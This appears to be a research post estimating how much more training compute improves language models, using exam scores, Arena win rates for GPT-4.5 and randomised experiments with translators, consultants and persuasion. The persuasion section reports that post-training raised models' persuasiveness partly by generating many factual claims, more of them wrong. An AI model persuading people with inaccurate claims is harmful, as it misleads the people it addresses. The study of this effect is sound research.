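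He estimates GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 at 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude of effective compute. GPT-3.5 seems to have had about a tenth of GPT-4's training compute, and OpenAI charged about a twentieth as much per token for it. He infers that GPT-3.5 was roughly ten times smaller and trained for about as long. A model that small would also be somewhat over-trained, which pushes the effective gap above one order of magnitude.

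| Exam | GPT-4's gain (SD) | SD per OOM, if the gap is 1 OOM | SD per OOM, if the gap is 1.5 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT reading and mathematics | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| GRE quantitative | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| LSAT | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| GRE verbal | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| AP calculus | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Average | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The average across exams supports Greenblatt's figure of about 1 SD per OOM, which he gives "with big error bars". Results for individual exams range from 0.3 to 1.9 SD per OOM.

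The measured gain depends heavily on the exam. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* puts GPT-3.5 at about the 10th percentile on the bar exam and GPT-4 at about the 90th, a gain of 2.6 SD. On AP English Literature, both models scored 2 out of 5, so the measured gain is zero. Gains can also vary widely between parts of the same exam, as Llama 2's did on the LSAT.

The conversion to SDs is also imprecise near the ends of the scale. AP exams have only five grades, and GPT-3.5 got the lowest in calculus, a grade that covers roughly the bottom 7% of candidates. It was 1.5 SD below average if it belonged at the 7th percentile and 2.3 SD below if it belonged at the 1st, so the largest gain in the table could change by about 0.8 SD without any change in the grade. GPT-4 was close to the maximum on GRE verbal, so Greenblatt warns that its gain there may be understated.

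An SD also means something different on each exam, because different people take each one. LSAT candidates are mostly graduates who want to study law, and a gain of 1 SD among them is probably larger than 1 SD among all adults.

The compute gap is the weakest part of the estimate, since OpenAI hasn't published the training compute for either model. If GPT-3.5 had used only as much compute as GPT-3, about 3e23 FLOP, the gap would be 1.8 OOM and the average gain would be 0.7 SD per OOM. Better methods, such as a mixture-of-experts design, would also lower the gain per OOM. Post-training probably didn't inflate the exam gains much, since it made no difference on average to GPT-4's multiple-choice scores.

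One SD per OOM is therefore a reasonable rough average for such exams, uncertain by at least a factor of two. At that rate, Llama 2 70B would score about 1 SD above the 7B model, and GPT-4 about 1.4 SD above the 70B model. The estimate relies on a single pair of models, so it can't show whether the next OOM after GPT-4 would add as much.

### GPT-4.5 as the next test

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest model. Because it isn't a reasoning model, it is the best available test of what more pre-training adds beyond GPT-4. But OpenAI doesn't attribute the gains to scale alone. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) credits them to more compute and data "along with architecture and optimization innovations", and mentions new ways of training large models on data from smaller ones.

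The announcement compares GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, the model most people were using. OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5 on 56.8%, 57.0% and 63.2% of queries in three categories. The Arena allows comparisons with other versions, including the original GPT-4.

| GPT-4.5 against | Judges | Win rate | Equivalent lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI's testers | 57% to 63% | 48 to 94 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | Arena, March 2025 | 66% | 113 |
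| GPT-4o, January 2025 version | Arena, March 2025 | 53% | 24 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | LMArena, October 2025 | 50% | 1 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | Arena, March 2025 | 77% | 212 |

Andrej Karpathy, who had access to GPT-4.5 for a few days before its release, said it used 10 times GPT-4's pre-training compute. That is within the range of 3 to 34 times implied by its reported chips and training time. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) quotes his verdict that "everything is a little bit better", in ways that were hard to point to. He recalled the same difficulty from a hackathon two years earlier, where he helped look for prompts on which GPT-4 clearly beat GPT-3.5. Such prompts existed, but convincing ones were hard to find.

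Karpathy also ran a public blind poll comparing answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o to five prompts. GPT-4o won four of the five rounds, according to Willison. Five rounds are weak evidence about the models' average quality. If each model independently had an even chance of winning each round, GPT-4o would win at least four 19% of the time. More voters wouldn't help much, because they would all be judging the same five pairs of answers. OpenAI's testers and the Arena's voters judged far more prompts and favoured GPT-4.5. Still, the poll shows that the improvement was too small to be obvious in a handful of examples.

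The gain was clearer on factual questions. On SimpleQA, a test of short, difficult factual questions, OpenAI reports 62.5% for GPT-4.5 and 38.2% for GPT-4o, a 2.7-fold rise in the odds of a right answer. Willison notes that both models' training data ended in October 2023, so GPT-4.5 didn't benefit from more recent information. The odds rose 2.2-fold on GPQA's science questions and only 1.4-fold on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software. OpenAI's small reasoning model, o3-mini, beat GPT-4.5 by 23 points on that coding test and by 51 on competition mathematics problems, but scored only 15% on SimpleQA.

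### Was GPT-4.5 a smaller jump?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that GPT-4 astonished people inside and outside OpenAI when it replaced GPT-3.5, and that researchers needed entirely new benchmarks, while nothing like that happened with GPT-4.5. He thinks loss could keep falling as the scaling laws predict while the gains people care about shrink. He imagines a model trained on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes. More rhymes would keep improving its predictions without making it more useful. He thinks something similar may happen once a model has read most published books and the remaining text is mostly Reddit comments.

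OpenAI's preference figures seem to support his view. Its testers preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 on 70.2% of prompts, and GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on at most 63.2%.

A LessWrong commenter replied that people were comparing GPT-4.5 with the wrong model, because GPT-4o is more like a "GPT-4.25". Some models of GPT-4o's generation may have had 4 or 5 times the original GPT-4's compute, which would leave GPT-4.5 only 3 or 4 times ahead of them, a gap of about 0.5 or 0.6 orders of magnitude. Users also saw the improvement in small steps, because by 2025 there were many well-known models between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, whereas in 2023 there had been few between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

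The figure of 4 or 5 times looks too high for GPT-4o itself, because it would mean at least 8e25 FLOP and Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o ends at 5e25. But the general point about the comparison seems right, because voters preferred GPT-4.5 to the original GPT-4 77% of the time.

Llama 2 gained about 65 points per OOM, which gives a rough check on both views. At that rate, a lead of 0.5 to 0.6 OOM over GPT-4o predicts a win rate of 55% or 56%, and a full OOM predicts 59%. The win rate among OpenAI's testers was 57% to 63%. The preference data therefore show no slowdown compared with the step from 7B to 70B, whichever compute gap is right.

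That check works only if GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o had equally good post-training, which is doubtful. GPT-4o gained 89 points in the Arena between its May 2024 and January 2025 versions, probably through post-training updates. By October 2025, the latest GPT-4o version on LMArena was level with GPT-4.5. Both were slightly ahead of GPT-5 in its high reasoning setting, even though GPT-5 is far better on difficult benchmarks. So scale can't explain all of GPT-4.5's 212-point lead over the original GPT-4, and its tie with a newer GPT-4o doesn't mean that scale added nothing.

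Ord argues that if GPT-4.5 received the same post-training improvements as GPT-4o, ten times the compute added little. If it didn't, he asks why OpenAI neglected its most expensive model. One reply is that reinforcement learning on smaller models offered more improvement for the money. The prices support this reply. According to Willison, GPT-4.5 cost 30 times as much as GPT-4o per input token and 15 times as much per output token. A company could reasonably drop such a model even if it was as good as past trends predicted.

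The tenfold rise in SWE-bench scores from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, offered as another reply to Ord, is weak evidence for scale. Most of the gain had already come with GPT-4o, which probably used about as much training compute as GPT-4. GPT-4o scored 30.7% on the Verified version, compared with 38.0% for GPT-4.5.

People also remember the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 differently. Another LessWrong commenter recalled having no trouble finding puzzles that GPT-3.5 failed and GPT-4 solved, and took praise for GPT-4.5's "taste" as a sign that nobody could find such examples this time. Karpathy remembered such examples being hard to find in 2023.

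Ord seems right that users noticed less, but the evidence doesn't show that an order of magnitude of compute had become less valuable. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4.5 is 11 points above GPT-4, nearly as much as GPT-4's 13 points over Llama 2 70B. The two-point difference between these gains is well within the margins of error, and the compute gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude.

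### The forecast beyond GPT-4

The original LessWrong commenter expected effective compute to grow by another 3 to 4 OOM within three to five years, as companies spent more on larger training runs. With enough good text, that would bring two more steps of improvement. The commenter thought there wasn't enough, even if developers added books that existed only as scanned images, and guessed at a total of 1.5 steps beyond GPT-4. The commenter later restated this as a prediction that scale alone would improve on GPT-4 about as much as GPT-4 improved on Llama 2 13B. That gap is 2.1 OOM of raw compute and 143 points in the November 2023 ratings, which corresponds to a 70% win rate for GPT-4.

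It is reasonable to worry that training text will run short. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, a model with GPT-4's compute should train on 7.7 trillion tokens. With 1,000 times that compute, it should train on about 220 trillion, roughly 15 times as many as Llama 3.1 was trained on, and with 10,000 times, nearly 700 trillion. Developers would need less text if some of the 3 to 4 orders of magnitude in effective compute came from better methods, which don't require proportionally more text.

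The comment dates from late 2023, so its window runs from late 2026 to late 2028. In the last figures available, compute was behind the faster schedule. Grok 4, the largest known training run, used about 1.4 OOM more compute than GPT-4. If methods improved 2.7 times a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated from loss, three years would add 1.3 OOM. A LessWrong commenter writing in early 2025 thought methods had improved by only about a factor of three since GPT-4, or 0.5 OOM. Together, these figures give Grok 4 1.9 to 2.7 OOM more effective compute than GPT-4, which is short of 3 OOM.

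The same early-2025 comment predicted training runs with 250 times GPT-4's raw compute in 2026 or 2027 and 2,500 times in 2028 or 2029. With better methods, the later runs would reach 10,000 to 25,000 times GPT-4's effective compute, or 4.0 to 4.4 OOM. The earlier runs would use about 5e27 FLOP, while Josh You didn't expect runs of about 1e27 FLOP before 2027.

Capability has improved by more than the commenter's two steps. Claude Fable 5's lead over GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index is nearly three times GPT-4's lead over Llama 2 70B. The forecast was about scale alone, so this doesn't refute it. If extra raw compute raised Grok 4's score at the same rate as Llama 3.1's, it would add about 11 points, a little less than one step.

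Exams won't help much in checking the rest. At 0.8 to 1.2 SD per OOM, the forecast implies a gain of 2.4 to 4.8 SD over GPT-4. Even the low end would put a model above all but about one in 2,500 LSAT candidates, and the exam has almost no questions that distinguish between test-takers at that level. A developer could test the forecast better by giving a small and a large base model the same reasoning training and publishing the compute and scores of both.

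## What randomised experiments with people show

Researchers have randomly chosen which model each person gets to test whether a larger model helps people finish a job sooner or changes their minds. Votes on which answers people prefer and exams of what a model can do unaided don't measure either effect.

Random assignment matters because people normally pick their own model. If skilled people prefer GPT-4, work done with GPT-4 will look better because of their skill. Assigning models at random makes the groups similar on average, so any difference in results comes from the models or from chance.

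But researchers can't randomise how companies trained those models, so the slope of people's results against compute has the same weakness as the earlier regressions on test scores. Models with more compute may be better for other reasons too. Both workplace experiments below estimate the slope from just 13 models.

### Translators

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) recruited 300 professional translators to turn short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one text unaided and then five more, either with one of 13 models or with no AI, for a total of 1,800 tasks. Experienced translators graded the work out of 7, and participants earned a bonus for each translation that scored at least 6.

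For every tenfold increase in a model's training compute, translators took 12.3% less time, their grades rose by 0.25 points (0.18 SD), and their earnings per minute rose by 16.1%. The earnings result is less certain than the paper suggests, because the text gives p = 0.001 but the coefficient and standard error in the table imply about 0.01.

Merali doesn't list the 13 models, but the graphs run from 10^23.5 to 10^26 FLOP. That range includes Llama 2 70B (10^23.9) and GPT-4 (10^25.3) but not Llama 2 7B (10^22.9), so the experiment gives direct evidence only about the second step, from 70B to GPT-4. The table applies the paper's fitted lines to the three models' compute.

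| Training compute | Time per translation | Grade out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (measured) | 601 seconds | 4.5 |
| Llama 2 7B (extrapolated) | 510 seconds | 4.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 458 seconds | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 387 seconds | 4.9 |

A model with Llama 2 70B's compute saves translators 142 seconds compared with no model, and one with GPT-4's compute saves another 72. A 70B-class model leaves grades where they were without AI, and only larger models raise them. The comparisons with no AI are rough, because Merali's preregistered plan split participants equally among 14 groups, so only about 22 translators worked without a model.

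The gap between Llama 2 7B and GPT-4 is 2.4 orders of magnitude (OOM) of compute. For gaps larger than one OOM, the paper multiplies 12.3% by the number of OOM, which gives a time saving of about 30% here. That is a percentage of the average time, 414 seconds. The same saving is 24% of the 510 seconds predicted for the 7B model. The second version of the paper also fits the logarithm of time, which gives 8.9% per OOM and 20% for the whole gap. So 20% to 30% seems a fair range, before allowing for chance.

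The 95% range for the 12.3% figure is 5% to 20%, which is probably too narrow. The published standard errors seem to treat each translator's five tasks as independent, although a fast translator will be fast on all five.

Less skilled translators gained more. Merali divided participants by how quickly they had translated the first text. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the time taken by 21.1% for the slower half and by 4.9% for the faster half, though the second effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Both percentages seem to be calculated from the same overall average time, which exaggerates the contrast a little because slower translators have more time to save.

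### Consultants, analysts and managers

Merali (2025) repeated the design in a second paper with the same main title, with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Their tasks included analysing a website test, choosing a steel supplier and drafting a plan for a company in a public relations crisis. Each task took about 26 minutes on average and paid $15, or $30 if expert graders scored the work at least 5 out of 7. According to Merali's post *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, the 13 models ranged from Llama 2 to GPT-5.

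Access to any model raised grades by 0.34 SD. The paper also reports an 81% rise in base earnings per minute, but this seems too high because the paper divides the gain by $0.69, which appears to be the estimate for one reference profession and task. Relative to the control group's plain average of $0.98, the gain is 50%. Average time per task fell by only 6%, which could easily be chance. Earnings per minute can rise by much more than that because a few very fast workers pull up the average.

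Each year of progress in models cut the time per task by about 8%, with a 95% range of roughly 0.5% to 15%. Each tenfold increase in compute cut it by an estimated 5.9%, but the 95% range for this effect runs from a 16% cut to a 6% increase, so the experiment doesn't establish that more compute saved these workers any time. The paper reports this cut as 6.3% and the post as 5.9%. Both figures come from the same coefficient, −0.0608 on the natural logarithm of time, which converts to 5.9%.

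In May 2025 Merali registered what seems to be this study with 16 models and five professions, including solicitors and software engineers, but the paper reports on 13 models and three professions.

### How much of the time saving came from compute

Merali attributes 56% of the yearly time saving to compute and the rest to better methods. The calculation is a subtraction:

- Time fell by 0.0069 log units per month of release date, or 0.083 per year.
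- Training compute grew about sixfold per year, which is 0.79 OOM.
- At 0.0608 log units per OOM, that growth accounts for 0.048 per year.
- The remaining 0.035 is credited to methods.

These figures put compute's share at 58%, as in the paper's discussion. The 56% in the abstract is apparently based on a slightly different monthly slope, 0.0071, from a regression that leaves out workers' personal details.

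The difference between 56% and 58% is tiny compared with the margin of error. If the yearly total is exactly right, the 95% range for compute's share runs from below zero to well over 100%, so compute could have contributed nothing or everything.

The two slopes also come from different groups of people. The compute slope is based only on the 316 tasks done with AI, while the yearly slope is based on 473 tasks, a third of them done without AI, with "no AI" counted as a model released in November 2022. Part of the 8% is therefore probably the benefit of having a model at all, which would make the yearly total too large and compute's share too small. But the larger models were often newer, so the compute slope may include some benefit from better methods, which would make compute's share too large. A regression on both release date and compute would be better than subtraction, though 13 models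 may be too few to separate the two effects.

The 56% is therefore weak support for the shares estimated from test scores, even where the numbers are similar.

The same problem affects the paper's forecast that language models will raise US productivity by about 20% over ten years. The forecast starts from the 81% gain and adds 8% a year, so it partly double-counts the benefit of having any AI. Replacing 81% with 50% alone lowers the forecast to about 14%.

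### Why better models didn't lead to better assisted work

Merali used nine tasks to compare written analysis with "agentic" work that needed outside tools, such as a spreadsheet or email. For the written tasks, graders also marked answers that the models had produced alone.

The models' own answers improved by 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The fitted line gives scores of 3.4 at Llama 2 7B's compute, 3.9 at Llama 2 70B's and 4.6 at GPT-4's. People averaged 3.5 without AI and about 4.3 with it, whichever model they had. Assisted scores changed by −0.03 points per tenfold increase in compute, with a 95% range of −0.33 to 0.27. Chance would not easily explain the difference between this slope and the one for the models' own answers.

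People working with a weak model did better than the model alone, but people working with a strong model did worse than it. The change comes at about 5e24 FLOP, between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4. The best models averaged over 6 alone, while people with access to them scored about 4.3.

Merali suggests that people can improve a draft only if it is slightly better than what they could write themselves, and that they make much better drafts worse, bringing them closer to their own level. Merali adds in a post that the mechanism is unknown and that the experiment wasn't designed to find it. Pay may have contributed, since a grade of 7 earned no more than a 5 and finishing quickly left time for other paid work. But pay can't be the whole explanation, because pasting in a strong model's answer would usually have earned the bonus with almost no effort. Perhaps people couldn't tell how good the answer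 was, or felt they ought to contribute something. They may also have asked for help with only part of the task, whereas the models working alone received all of it.

Translators did produce better work with larger models, so the flat result doesn't hold for every task. A professional translator can check a sentence against the original in seconds, while it is much harder to tell whether one crisis plan is better than another.

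### Persuasion

The experiment that best isolates scale measured changes of opinion. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) gave all the open models the same post-training and compared sizes within families where they could. In total, 24 models wrote 720 short messages on ten US political issues. Then 25,982 American adults read a message from a model, a message from a person or nothing before giving their opinion.

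A message from a model of average size, about 38 billion parameters, moved opinion 5.8 percentage points toward the position it argued for. Each tenfold increase in parameters added 2.9 points (95% range 1.5 to 4.3; 1.26 points per unit of the natural logarithm of parameters). In a family like Llama 2, where every size trains on the same text, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same 2.9 points. If training text grew in proportion to model size, ten times the parameters would take a hundred times the compute, so each tenfold increase in compute would add about 1.5 points.

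Hackenburg and colleagues call this "sharply diminishing returns". Returns do diminish per parameter, since going from 70B to 700B adds only as much as going from 7B to 70B. But each tenfold increase in parameters adds the same amount on this curve, and a test for extra curvature found none. The logarithmic shape alone therefore gives no reason to expect less from the step to GPT-4 than from the step to 70B.

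Their evidence for a ceiling comes from scoring each model out of 3 for whether its messages were readable, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Models that scored 2 or less persuaded nobody, and once they adjusted for this score, size no longer predicted persuasiveness. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had perfect scores, and neither was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5 7B. Most of the slope may therefore come from small models that couldn't write a usable message. If so, 2.9 points is too high for the step from a competent 7B model to a 70B one. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the slope.

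*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied conversations rather than single messages, testing 19 models on 707 issues in three experiments with 76,977 people. Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting by as much as 27%, and the researchers expect both to matter more than scale in the near future. In the earlier study, ten times the parameters added 2.9 points to an average effect of 5.8, an increase of about 50%. On that rough comparison, the best post-training raised persuasiveness about as much as a tenfold increase in model size, and it usually costs far less. Post-training also made the models less accurate, because they persuaded people by producing many factual claims, more of which were wrong.

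A ceiling on how persuasive short messages can be may not apply to conversation. In the 2024 study, no model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI against elite debaters, including four world champions, and the AI was more persuasive. Because that experiment compares AI with people, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from scale.

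### Why users gain less than benchmarks suggest

Exam results suggested a gain of about 1 SD per OOM of effective compute, but translators' grades rose by only 0.18 SD. Part of the difference comes from which SD is used. The 0.18 figure uses the spread of all grades, which varied a lot between languages and texts. Among comparable translations, the gain is about 0.25 SD. In the 2025 experiment, even the models' unaided answers improved by only about 0.3 SD of human grades per OOM, so much of the gap with exams is present before users are involved. A business memo has no single right answer, so better reasoning may earn only a few more marks, and disagreement between graders widens the spread of grades, which makes the gain smaller in SDs.

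Time savings also have a limit, because a translator still has to read the original, check the translation and submit it, however good the model is. If those steps take five minutes of a seven-minute task, even a perfect model saves only two minutes, or 29%. Every extra right answer counts fully towards a larger model's benchmark score, but it helps the user only when the smaller model's answer would have needed more work.

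Many tasks also have a point beyond which a better answer makes little difference. A political message has to be readable and make its case, and a 7B model can often manage that. Benchmark designers, by contrast, choose questions that current models get wrong. Similarly, the faster translators may have gained little because they could already do most of what the larger models offered.

The experiments may still understate the benefit of scale in 2026. Participants used an ordinary text chat, without tools or code, for tasks of about half an hour, according to Merali's post. This may partly explain the weak results on agentic tasks. That weakness is also less clear than the paper suggests. Before adjusting for workers' backgrounds, newer models cut time by 10.7% a year on written tasks and 4.8% on agentic ones, but after the adjustment both figures are about 10%.

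The 0.51-point slope may be a better guide than the flat slope to the value of a model that works alone, because no user limits its output. Merali plans to run a similar experiment on machine-learning research projects that last several days, where a model's mistakes have more time to build up and a better model might save much more.
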